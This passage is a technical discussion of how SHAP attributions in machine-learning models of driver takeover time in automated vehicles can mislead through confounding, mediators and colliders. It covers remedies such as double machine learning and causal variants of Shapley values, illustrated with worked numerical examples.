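The eye measures of awareness end at the takeover request, while the eye measures of capacity cover the same period as takeover time, steering and braking. The two groups therefore differ in timing as well as in what they are supposed to measure. The capacity group may predict these outcomes better because of this overlap, rather than because capacity governs deliberate responses. The published comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

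The clearest result for awareness comes from data recorded before the takeover request. Drivers who looked at the road more often in the preceding 30 seconds generally looked back at it sooner after the request. A car with an eye tracker could use this glance data, whether or not it reflects awareness.

### Traffic density and the memory task

Liang and colleagues varied traffic density and the memory task but used neither as a predictor of takeover time. Both could affect the capacity rating and the takeover time. In the companion article, density and the task explained 18% of the variation in the capacity rating, and drivers reported less capacity in heavier traffic. Heavier traffic could also delay the first steering input, because drivers need to check whether the left lane is free.

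In the following invented data, takeover time depends on traffic and not at all on capacity:

| | Takeovers with high capacity | Takeovers with low capacity | Average takeover time in both groups (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 80 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Dense traffic | 20 | 80 | 3.5 |

The average takeover time is 2.7 seconds with high capacity ratings and 3.3 seconds with low ones, because most of the low ratings come from dense traffic. In a model that uses only capacity, the SHAP values are −0.3 for high ratings and +0.3 for low ones. If the researcher adds traffic density, capacity no longer improves the predictions, and its interventional SHAP values fall to zero. The values for density are −0.5 in light traffic and +0.5 in dense traffic.

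Liang and colleagues rely on drivers' perceptions because, they argue, these already reflect everything relevant about the situation. If so, capacity is a mediator. Dense traffic leaves drivers with less spare capacity, which delays them.

The study's data could test this argument. If traffic and the memory task affect takeover time only through capacity, adding both conditions to the model should not lower its error. Every driver also experienced all nine combinations in a balanced order, so comparing average takeover times at each traffic density would give a direct estimate of the effect of traffic.

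### Braking, speed and automation level

Sekadakis, Garefalakis and colleagues (2025) achieved a much higher R², 0.871 on test data, in *Analyzing SHAP values of XGBoost algorithms* (*Displays*). According to a summary of their SHAP results by NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, Level 3 automation raised the predicted takeover time, and hard braking generally went with shorter times. Speeds of 80 to 110 km/h went with somewhat longer times, and higher speeds with shorter ones.

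Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate action, often braking, so how hard the driver brakes can't affect takeover time. Hard braking goes with short takeover times, which suggests that urgent situations make drivers both react quickly and brake hard. The researchers also interpret it this way. If slow drivers had to brake harder to avoid an obstacle, hard braking would go with long takeover times instead.

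Variation in speed was another important predictor. Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, uses it along with takeover time and acceleration to describe three styles of driving after the transition. Drivers in the "passive-slow" group, for example, were slow to respond and then drove with little variation in speed. These measures are useful for describing drivers, but a car doesn't have them when it issues the takeover request.

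Speed could be measured either when the car issues the takeover request or during the takeover. Speed at the request is available in time to predict the takeover, but average speed over the takeover would already depend on whether the driver had braked.

Automation level is known in advance, but it is hard to separate from the time budget. *Examining Factors Affecting Takeover Time in Automated Driving using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Sekadakis, Trösterer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier article from the same research project, describes a simulator experiment in which 39 drivers had 5 seconds to take over from Level 2 automation and 15 seconds from Level 3. If every Level 3 takeover has the longer budget, no analysis of these data alone can separate the effects of level and budget, and a SHAP value for either may include the effect of both.

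Sekadakis also fitted a regression to results from earlier studies, which provides a rough outside estimate. Each additional second of time budget added 0.111 seconds to takeover time, and Level 3 added 0.307 seconds, so the ten extra seconds would add 1.11 seconds, almost four times as much as Level 3. However, urgent takeovers were 2.3 seconds slower in the same regression, while Zhang and colleagues found that urgency makes drivers faster, so the estimates may be unreliable.

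The 2024 article relies even more on measurements taken during or after the takeover. Sekadakis and colleagues used XGBoost's gain scores, which measure how much the splits on each predictor reduce the error. Trust in the car's interface ranked first, with 25% of the total gain, and they infer that trust significantly influences how drivers respond. But drivers reported their trust in a survey during the experiment, so their experience of the takeovers may have affected their answers.

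The interface could also explain part of the link between trust and takeover time. About half of the drivers used a new interface with countdowns and spoken guidance. They tended to report more trust and took longer to take over, although they noticed the request sooner. The interface accounted for only 7% of the gain, but some of its effect may be included in the gain for trust and for the time drivers took to notice the request, which was also a predictor.

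### Takeover time as a predictor of crashes

A predictor recorded too late to be used in a warning can still be a cause of the outcome. Wang and colleagues predicted crashes from takeover time, vehicle speed, peak lateral acceleration, peak braking, traffic volume, length of warning and the driver's task. Slow takeovers, watching videos and playing games were all associated with a higher crash risk.

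Watching a video could cause crashes partly by delaying the takeover, which makes takeover time a mediator. Suppose that a video delays the takeover by one second and that each second adds 4 percentage points to the crash risk. The video adds another 2 points in other ways, perhaps because the driver has missed what nearby cars were doing. In total, it raises the risk by 6 points. If half of the drivers watch a video and the effects simply add up, two correct models can give these results:

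| Predictors in the model | Difference the model attributes to the video | SHAP value for a driver with a video |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 6 points | +3 points |
| Video and takeover time | 2 points | +1 point |

The second model may predict crashes better, but it assigns the effect of the delay to takeover time. A reader who uses the video's SHAP values to judge how dangerous videos are would underestimate the danger by two thirds.

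A mediator can also make an earlier cause look more important than it is. In the crash model, longer warnings were associated with lower risk. Suppose three extra seconds of warning reduce the risk by 9 points for drivers with the same takeover time. The longer warning also leads drivers to take over one second later, which raises the risk by 4 points. The total benefit is 5 points, but a model that includes takeover time attributes a 9-point reduction to the warning.

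Including takeover time can also create a less obvious bias. If a video delays everyone by a second, a driver who watched one and took over in three seconds would have needed only two without it. The model compares this naturally quick driver with someone who took three seconds without a video. If naturally quick drivers also crash less for other reasons, such as skill, the video will look safer than it is. This bias makes even the 2 points for the video's other effects hard to estimate.

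The measures of vehicle motion describe the manoeuvre itself. Harder braking was associated with a lower crash risk, whereas Liang and colleagues treat hard braking as a sign of a poor takeover. Both can be right, since a driver who responds late may have to brake hard to avoid a crash. But peak braking and peak lateral acceleration are measured too late to be used in choosing the time budget.

### What the car knows at the request

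The predictors in these studies fall on the following timeline:

| Time | What researchers can record | Could the car use it at the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drive | Age, driving experience | Yes, if the driver has provided it |
| During earlier takeovers | Takeover times, capacity ratings | Yes, if the car has stored them |
| Last 30 seconds before the request | Glances at the road, current task, traffic density | Yes, with suitable sensors |
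| At the request | Speed, automation level, time budget | Yes |
| Between the request and the first input | First look at the road, time until the driver notices the request | No |
| At the first input | Takeover time | No |
| From the first input to the end of the manoeuvre | Peak braking, peak steering, variation in speed | No |
| After the takeover | Ratings of capacity, risk and satisfaction | No |

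Retraining a model with only the predictors from the first four rows would show how much of its accuracy depends on later information. The Delft data would allow a useful version of this test, which could include traffic density, the memory task, eye movements before the request and the capacity rating from the same driver's previous takeover.

The next takeover can't have influenced that earlier rating. If the rating still helped to predict takeover time in the same traffic and with the same task, reverse causation within a single takeover could not explain why. Some drivers might still be generally slower and less confident, so the result would not prove that low capacity delays takeovers.

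A car can't collect a capacity rating from the driver in the middle of a takeover. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires provide no continuous data, and suggest eye movements, heart rate or brain activity as substitutes. Researchers would first need to check that signals recorded before the takeover request track the driver's capacity at that time. Signals that match only the ratings given after the takeover could reflect how it went.

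Measurements made during a takeover can still be used for predictions made later in that takeover. One second after the request, a car may have recorded whether the driver has looked up, and a model could use this to predict how much longer the driver will need. Researchers would have to train the model on drivers who had not yet taken over at one second, using only data recorded by then. The prediction would come too late for the car to warn the driver earlier, but the car could still slow down.

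## When SHAP values match causal effects

A predictor that the car can record before the request may still have a misleading SHAP value, because something measured early is not necessarily a cause. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated data in which they set every effect. The article, which Scott Lundberg co-wrote, is part of SHAP's documentation.

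### Subscriptions with known causes

The simulation has 10,000 customers, who either renew a subscription or let it lapse. Dillon and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict renewal from eight predictors. They withheld how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs each has run into, both of which a real company would find hard to measure.

SHAP put discounts, advertising and bug reports in the top three. All three are misleading as advice on how to keep customers:

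| Predictor | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts lower the prediction | Small increase |
| Ad spending | More spending raises the prediction | None |
| Bugs reported | More reports raise the prediction | None |
| Regional economy | A better economy raises the prediction | Increase |
| Sales calls | More calls raise it, but by too little | Increase |

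The SHAP values for discounts have the wrong sign because the simulated sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less. In the simulation's formula, the largest possible discount (50%) raises a 50% chance of renewal to about 54%, while one standard deviation more need raises the same 50% chance to about 78%. Since the model has no data on need, a large discount mainly indicates low need. Switching between conditional and interventional SHAP values would not correct the sign, because the model's predictions fall as the discount rises.

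Bug reports have the same hidden cause, which is need for the product. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them. Running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely, but reporting it has no effect on renewal.

For advertising, by contrast, the data contain everything needed to estimate the causal effect correctly. The simulated company advertises to heavy users and to customers whose product was recently upgraded, and both groups renew more often. Ad spending therefore combines information about two real causes of renewal in one variable. Because XGBoost favours simple models, it can use that variable in place of the causes. This error is also harder to notice because people expect advertising to work.

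SHAP got the economy right because Dillon and colleagues drew its values independently of everything else, so no other variable could distort the association.

The number of sales calls is also random, but calls lead to further interactions with the customer, which are another predictor. Each call adds about 0.27 to the log-odds of renewal. Only 0.035 of this is direct, while 0.105 comes through interactions and 0.126 through a greater need for the product. The model attributes much of the effect to interactions. When Dillon and colleagues retrained it with sales calls as the only predictor, the SHAP values came closer to the true causal effect.

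### An alert that seems to slow drivers down

A takeover study could mislead in the same way as the discount plot. Suppose half of the drivers are drowsy, which adds 1.0 second to their takeover time. The car has two alerts, and the stronger one makes any driver 0.3 seconds faster. A drowsiness monitor selects the alert, so 80% of drowsy drivers and 20% of the others get the stronger one.

| | Share of takeovers | Takeover time (s) |
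|---|---|---|
| Not drowsy, ordinary alert | 40% | 2.0 |
| Not drowsy, stronger alert | 10% | 1.7 |
| Drowsy, ordinary alert | 10% | 3.0 |
| Drowsy, stronger alert | 40% | 2.7 |

If the researcher has no record of drowsiness, the data show an average of 2.5 seconds with the stronger alert and 2.2 seconds with the ordinary one. A model trained on these data predicts exactly these averages. The base value is 2.35, so the stronger alert gets a SHAP value of +0.15 and the ordinary one −0.15.

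These values are correct as predictions, because a driver who gets the stronger alert is likely to be slower. But if a car maker removed the stronger alert because of the plot, the drivers who now get it would take over 0.3 seconds later.

With interventional values, adding drowsiness to the model corrects the sign. The stronger alert gets −0.15, and drowsiness gets +0.5. With conditional values, the sign can still be wrong. For a drowsy driver with the stronger alert, the alert gets +0.045, because the value averages over two orders, and in the order that reveals the alert first, the alert still indicates drowsiness. TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode gives the alert −0.105 if the tree splits on drowsiness first and 0 if it splits on the alert first.

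If the alert is randomised, its SHAP values match its causal effect even when drowsiness isn't recorded. If a coin toss decides which alert each driver gets, half of the drivers in each group are drowsy, and the averages are 2.2 seconds with the stronger alert and 2.5 with the ordinary one. The SHAP values are −0.15 and +0.15. Sarpong and Commey note that conditional and interventional values agree when the predictors are independent, so randomisation also removes the need to choose between them.

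### Double machine learning

When nobody randomised the alert but the data include drowsiness, a researcher can estimate the effect directly instead of reading it off an explanation. Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning, a method set out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016). It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the alert from the confounders. Here the only confounder is drowsiness, and the predicted chance of the stronger alert is 0.8 for drowsy drivers and 0.2 for the others.
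2. Train a second model to predict takeover time from the same confounders, without the alert. It predicts 2.76 seconds for drowsy drivers and 1.94 for the others.
3. Subtract both predictions from the actual values, and measure how the leftover variation in takeover time depends on the leftover variation in the alert.

With 1 for the stronger alert and 0 for the ordinary one, the leftovers are:

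| | Alert minus prediction | Time minus prediction (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Not drowsy, ordinary alert | −0.2 | +0.06 |
| Not drowsy, stronger alert | +0.8 | −0.24 |
| Drowsy, ordinary alert | −0.8 | +0.24 |
| Drowsy, stronger alert | +0.2 | −0.06 |

In every row, the second number is −0.3 times the first, which is the true effect. Real data are noisier, so the third step fits a line through the leftovers:

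θ = Σ (Aᵢ − a(Xᵢ)) (Tᵢ − t(Xᵢ)) / Σ (Aᵢ − a(Xᵢ))²

Here A is the alert, T the takeover time, X the confounders, and a and t are the two trained models.

Subtracting the estimated effect of drowsiness and then comparing takeover times with and without the alert can give a biased result, because machine learning models shrink their estimates to avoid overfitting. If a model estimates that drowsiness adds 0.8 seconds instead of 1.0, this simpler method gives −0.18 for the alert instead of −0.3. Double machine learning still gives −0.3 with the same error in its model of takeover time, because the leftovers of the alert average zero both among drowsy drivers and among the others. An error in the alert model does bias the estimate, but only slightly if the model of takeover time is right. If the alert model predicted 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate would be −0.28 with the correct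 model of takeover time and −0.22 with the wrong one.

The method also needs cross-fitting, in which the predictions for each case come from models trained on other cases. Otherwise a model could fit the noise in a takeover and remove part of the variation that the third step requires. All of one driver's takeovers should stay in the same fold. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, similarly kept each recruiter's job advertisements together.

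In the renewal simulation, Dillon and colleagues adjusted for the other seven predictors and found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85). This is correct, but the test may not have been very sensitive. In most of the simulated data, ad spending is between 90% and 99% of the customer's monthly usage, so it varies very little independently of usage, and the p-value could have been large even if advertising had an effect.

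### What adjustment cannot repair

Double machine learning can only adjust for recorded confounders. Dillon and colleagues applied it to discounts, again with the other seven predictors as controls, and estimated a large negative effect. In the alert example, if drowsiness isn't recorded, there is nothing to adjust for and the estimate is +0.3 seconds. The error would not be detectable from the p-value, because more data make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

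Every kind of driver also needs some chance of getting each alert. If all drowsy drivers got the stronger alert, the alert they got would never differ from the one predicted for them, so they would contribute nothing to the estimate. The simulator study by Sekadakis and colleagues has the same problem if automation level and time budget always changed together.

Adjusting for a consequence of the predictor causes a different error. If the controls included the variable "interactions", double machine learning would estimate only the part of a sales call's effect that does not pass through interactions. Dillon and colleagues still consider it generally safer to control for a variable when in doubt, because they think a missing control tends to make effects appear that don't exist, while a needless one tends to hide or split real effects. Their advice is reasonable for variables recorded before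 the takeover request but poor for anything recorded later, because controlling for a shared consequence of two variables can create an association between them where none existed.

The result can also depend heavily on the choice of model. Ahrens and colleagues estimated how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job on Amazon's MTurk platform, using 258,352 postings and 12 prediction models. The estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Three versions of XGBoost predicted both pay and filling time far better than the other models on held-out data, and their estimates were all between −0.04 and −0.06. Checking held-out accuracy would therefore have prevented the worst errors here, and Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying a diverse set of models.

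Takeover researchers have much less data. In another example by Ahrens and colleagues, on hospital costs, one double machine learning estimate used data from 228 people. Its standard error was about twice that of a conventional method that assumes simple formulas for the confounders. With a few hundred takeovers, a well-chosen regression may be as useful as double machine learning.

### Predictors that experimenters can randomise

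Takeover researchers have an advantage over the subscription company because they can assign many of their predictors. Wang and Zhou note that simulators let researchers control the timing of the request, the driver's other tasks, traffic density, urgency and interface design. Researchers can also assign the time budget, because the timing of the request fixes it, as Liang and colleagues explain in their review. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites several experiments on the timing and type of alert.

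Drivers arrive with their age, experience, training and trust, and nobody assigns their gaze, pupil size or heart rate. Researchers can manipulate some driver states. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment on takeovers at different alcohol levels, and a researcher could assign drivers to a night with or without sleep. But randomising something that influences a measurement doesn't randomise the measurement. If a sleepless night lowers heart rate and slows takeovers, that is evidence about the effect of sleep, not of heart rate.

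Even for a randomised predictor, SHAP values can be read as causal effects only if several other conditions hold, including that the other predictors are not mediators. If the stronger alert works entirely by making drivers look up sooner, its SHAP values may be zero in a model that includes the time of the first look at the road.

The order of conditions also has to be random or balanced. If every driver got the ordinary alert first and the stronger one second, the measured difference between the alerts would include the one-second practice effect that Zhang and colleagues found, which is more than three times the size of the alert's own effect.

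Missing responses can make randomised groups no longer comparable. Suppose a tenth of drowsy drivers sleep through the ordinary alert, and the researcher drops them because they have no takeover time. The stronger alert wakes such drivers, but they need 8 seconds to take over. With random assignment, both averages are now 2.47 seconds, so a useful alert appears to have no effect.

The reader also has to convert the size, since the stronger alert's SHAP value of −0.15 is only half of its effect.

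For a single randomised predictor, comparing the two average takeover times is simpler and also gives a confidence interval. A model becomes useful when the effect may vary, for example if the stronger alert helps drowsy drivers more than others. Only the alert is randomised, however, so if it helped older drivers more, the reason could be their age or something else that differs between older and younger drivers.

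### Causal assumptions inside the attribution

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the calculation of SHAP values. Ordinary SHAP averages over every order in which the predictors could be revealed. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. The researcher needs to know only some of the causal order, and predictors without a known order can appear in any sequence.

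In the alert example, drowsiness influences which alert the driver gets, so it has to be revealed before the alert. For a drowsy driver with the stronger alert, revealing drowsiness raises the expected time from 2.35 to 2.76, and revealing the alert then lowers it to 2.7. The asymmetric values are +0.41 for drowsiness and −0.06 for the alert. The alert's value is small because 80% of drowsy drivers get the stronger alert. For a drowsy driver with the ordinary alert, the alert's value would be +0.24. The difference between the two alert values is 0.3, which is the alert's true effect.

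Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all orders but change the expected prediction to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" means setting the predictors in S by hand and letting the consequences follow. Setting the alert by hand doesn't change drowsiness, so half of the drivers are still drowsy. But making a driver drowsy raises the chance of the stronger alert to 80%. Interventional SHAP values leave out such effects of one input on another because they treat the inputs as unconnected.

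For the drowsy driver with the stronger alert, the versions compare as follows:

| Version | Drowsiness | Stronger alert |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +0.5 | −0.15 |
| Conditional | +0.305 | +0.045 |
| Asymmetric | +0.41 | −0.06 |
| Causal | +0.455 | −0.105 |

The causal value for drowsiness has a direct part of +0.5 and an indirect part of −0.045. The indirect part arises because drowsiness tends to lead to the stronger alert. Heskes and colleagues' method can report the two parts separately. This would be useful for a driver trait that acts through a mediator, since interventional values contain only direct effects.

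All four versions depend on having drowsiness in the model. If it is missing, the alert is the only predictor and every version gives it +0.15. The causal values describe effects on the model's prediction, which does rise when the input changes from the ordinary alert to the stronger one. Adding causal assumptions about the predictors can't correct a model that has learned a confounded relationship between them and the outcome.

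### How asymmetric and causal values performed

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before all other features in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it also helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric values may better describe how sex relates to income, but the true effects are unknown, so this example can't confirm that the method works.

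A simulation of college admissions is a stronger test. In one version, gender affects admission only through the choice of department. In the other, men also get more referrals, which the data don't record. Frye and colleagues revealed the department before gender, to measure what gender adds once the department is known. The asymmetric value of gender was close to zero in the first version and clearly above zero in the second. The method therefore detected the effect of the unrecorded referrals, but only because the researchers already knew to treat the path through department as fair.

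Heskes and colleagues used XGBoost to predict bike rentals in Washington and specified that the season influences the weather. They compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13°C and both with just over 6,100 predicted rentals. Interventional values were nearly the same for the two days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season. Causal values divided the attribution between season and temperature, which makes sense because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues argue that people find such explanations natural, but they did not test this claim, and they call for user studies.

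They also object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when a researcher adds a causal link of zero strength. In their example, the prediction depends on whether two unrelated yes-or-no predictors differ, and each predictor gets a value of 1/4. If the researcher then declares that the first precedes the second, without changing the data or the model, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, while the causal values stay at 1/4.

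Causal values require more knowledge. In *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both, the user supplies a causal order, which may be partial. For causal values, the user must also specify whether the predictors within each group share a hidden common cause or influence each other. Takeover researchers could get much of the order from the time of each measurement, since an effect can't precede its cause. They would often have to guess the rest, such as whether heart rate and pupil size both depend on mental workload or one affects the other. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions cancel the benefit of their method and want a domain expert to check them first.

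### Learning the causal graph from the data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to avoid such guesses. Their method first runs the PC algorithm, which links every pair of variables and then removes the link between any two that are unrelated after adjusting for others. The PC algorithm then looks for patterns that reveal the direction of the remaining links. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each link. Causal SHAP multiplies each predictor's attribution by its share of the total causal strength and rescales the results so that they again add up to the prediction.

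In a simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which does not affect the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a value of zero, while the standard Kernel SHAP method gave it 1.95. Causal SHAP gives no weight to a predictor without a path to the outcome in the causal graph, so the result mainly shows that the PC algorithm found the right graph. The data were simple and met the algorithm's assumption that there are no hidden variables.

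For smoking and stress, Ng and colleagues compared the methods with a "ground truth" that was also a set of SHAP values, calculated with fewer predictors. Causal SHAP came closest, with a value of 5.35 for smoking against the "ground truth" of 5.22. The row they label RMSE actually contains sums of squared errors, which doesn't change the ranking of the methods but makes the size of the published errors hard to interpret.

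The evidence for Causal SHAP from real data is weak. Ng and colleagues added predictors to a random forest in the order of importance each method gave them, and measured how well the forest distinguished patients from healthy people. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and the best competitor 0.8589, with a standard deviation of more than 0.02 between runs. On colorectal cancer data, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Predictors can also raise the score in this test without being causes.

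This approach would fail in the alert example. Any two of drowsiness, the alert and takeover time are related, even after adjusting for the third. The PC algorithm would therefore keep all three links and have no basis for choosing their directions. The researcher knows from the order of events, not from the correlations, that takeover time can't influence which alert the car gave.

Causal SHAP can also misrepresent the model. If a forest uses coffee to predict cancer, changing the coffee input changes its prediction, even if causal SHAP gives coffee an attribution of zero.

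### When the predictors are effects

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) study models that infer a cause from its effects. They simulate a diabetes test in which some patients eat breakfast first. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. A high glucose reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast, so conventional Shapley values show carbohydrates lowering the predicted chance of diabetes. A reader could wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease. Glucose is a collider, a shared effect of two variables, and holding it fixed makes them appear related.

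Takeover research has similar models, such as those that infer drowsiness from heart rate. If a hot cabin also raises heart rate, the model should treat the same heart rate differently in a hot cabin than in a cool one. SHAP then attributes part of the drowsiness prediction to temperature, even if temperature is unrelated to drowsiness.

Martin and Haufe's solution is to observe the predictor of interest but set the others by hand. The importance of predictor j alongside a set S of others is

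E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

and cc-Shapley averages this over all sets with the usual Shapley weights. Setting glucose by hand breaks its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates correctly get zero. In a second simulation, conventional values showed a high body mass index lowering the risk of type 2 diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe also applied the method to real measurements of eight proteins, where the results came closer to each protein's own association with the target. That is encouraging, but the correct attributions are unknown.

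They report that Heskes and colleagues' causal values still give carbohydrates a negative role in the breakfast example. A modified form of the asymmetric values handles the example correctly but can give zero to a predictor connected to its cause only through another effect.

cc-Shapley has costs of its own. It requires the full causal graph without hidden confounders, needs two fitted models for every predictor and every set, and produces values that don't add up to the prediction. It also deliberately keeps a predictor's own non-causal association with the outcome, because otherwise glucose could get no credit for revealing diabetes. In the alert example this leaves the wrong sign. Even with drowsiness recorded, a drowsy driver's stronger alert gets +0.045, the same as with conditional values. The method is therefore suited to finding informative signs of a driver's state, but not to choosing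 an alert.

### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Ragodos and colleagues found that many business papers treat SHAP values as facts about the data. They recommend instead using SHAP to propose hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. On this view, occasional errors in the attributions matter less because later tests will reveal them.

The renewal simulation partly supports this. In Dillon and colleagues' story, the analysts find the SHAP results for discounts and bug reports strange, so they ask their business colleagues, who explain how the sales staff choose discounts. The analysts discover the hidden confounder because the SHAP plot looks wrong. A takeover researcher who sees that a stronger alert raises the predicted time could likewise ask how the car chooses which alert to use.

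Plausible errors are less likely to prompt such questions. Of the three top-ranked predictors in the simulation, only discounts affect renewal, and a company that worked down the list would spend money on advertising before it found out that advertising has no effect. A low rank is not a safe reason to drop a hypothesis either. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) showed that removing a predictor with a low Shapley value can make a model worse, while removing one with a high value may do no harm. They also concluded that the value does not reflect a variable's causal relationship with the outcome.

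SHAP values can suggest the wrong direction for a hypothesis. Ragodos and colleagues found that their signs often disagreed with the true effects, even when the effects were linear and the predictors independent. Part of the reason is that SHAP values are measured relative to the average. If each extra second of time budget adds 0.1 seconds to the prediction and the average budget is 7 seconds, a driver with 5 seconds gets a SHAP value of −0.2, although the effect of a longer budget is positive. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing by the distance from the average, which here gives −0.2 / −2 = 0.1. This improved the agreement but did not make it complete. Reading the slope of a dependence plot instead of single values also avoids this particular error.

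Using SHAP in this way makes more sense when tests are expensive, as takeover experiments often are. In Liang and colleagues' simulator data, takeover times had a standard deviation of about 1.3 seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-second difference between two alerts, a researcher would need about 300 drivers per alert if each driver took over once, though fewer if each driver tried both. Researchers can't run such an experiment for all 21 predictors in a model like Kim and Jo's, so they have to choose which ones to test. SHAP values can help them choose, alongside earlier experiments and knowledge of what a car maker could change. The test should then use new drivers, because the data that suggested a hypothesis will usually seem to support it.
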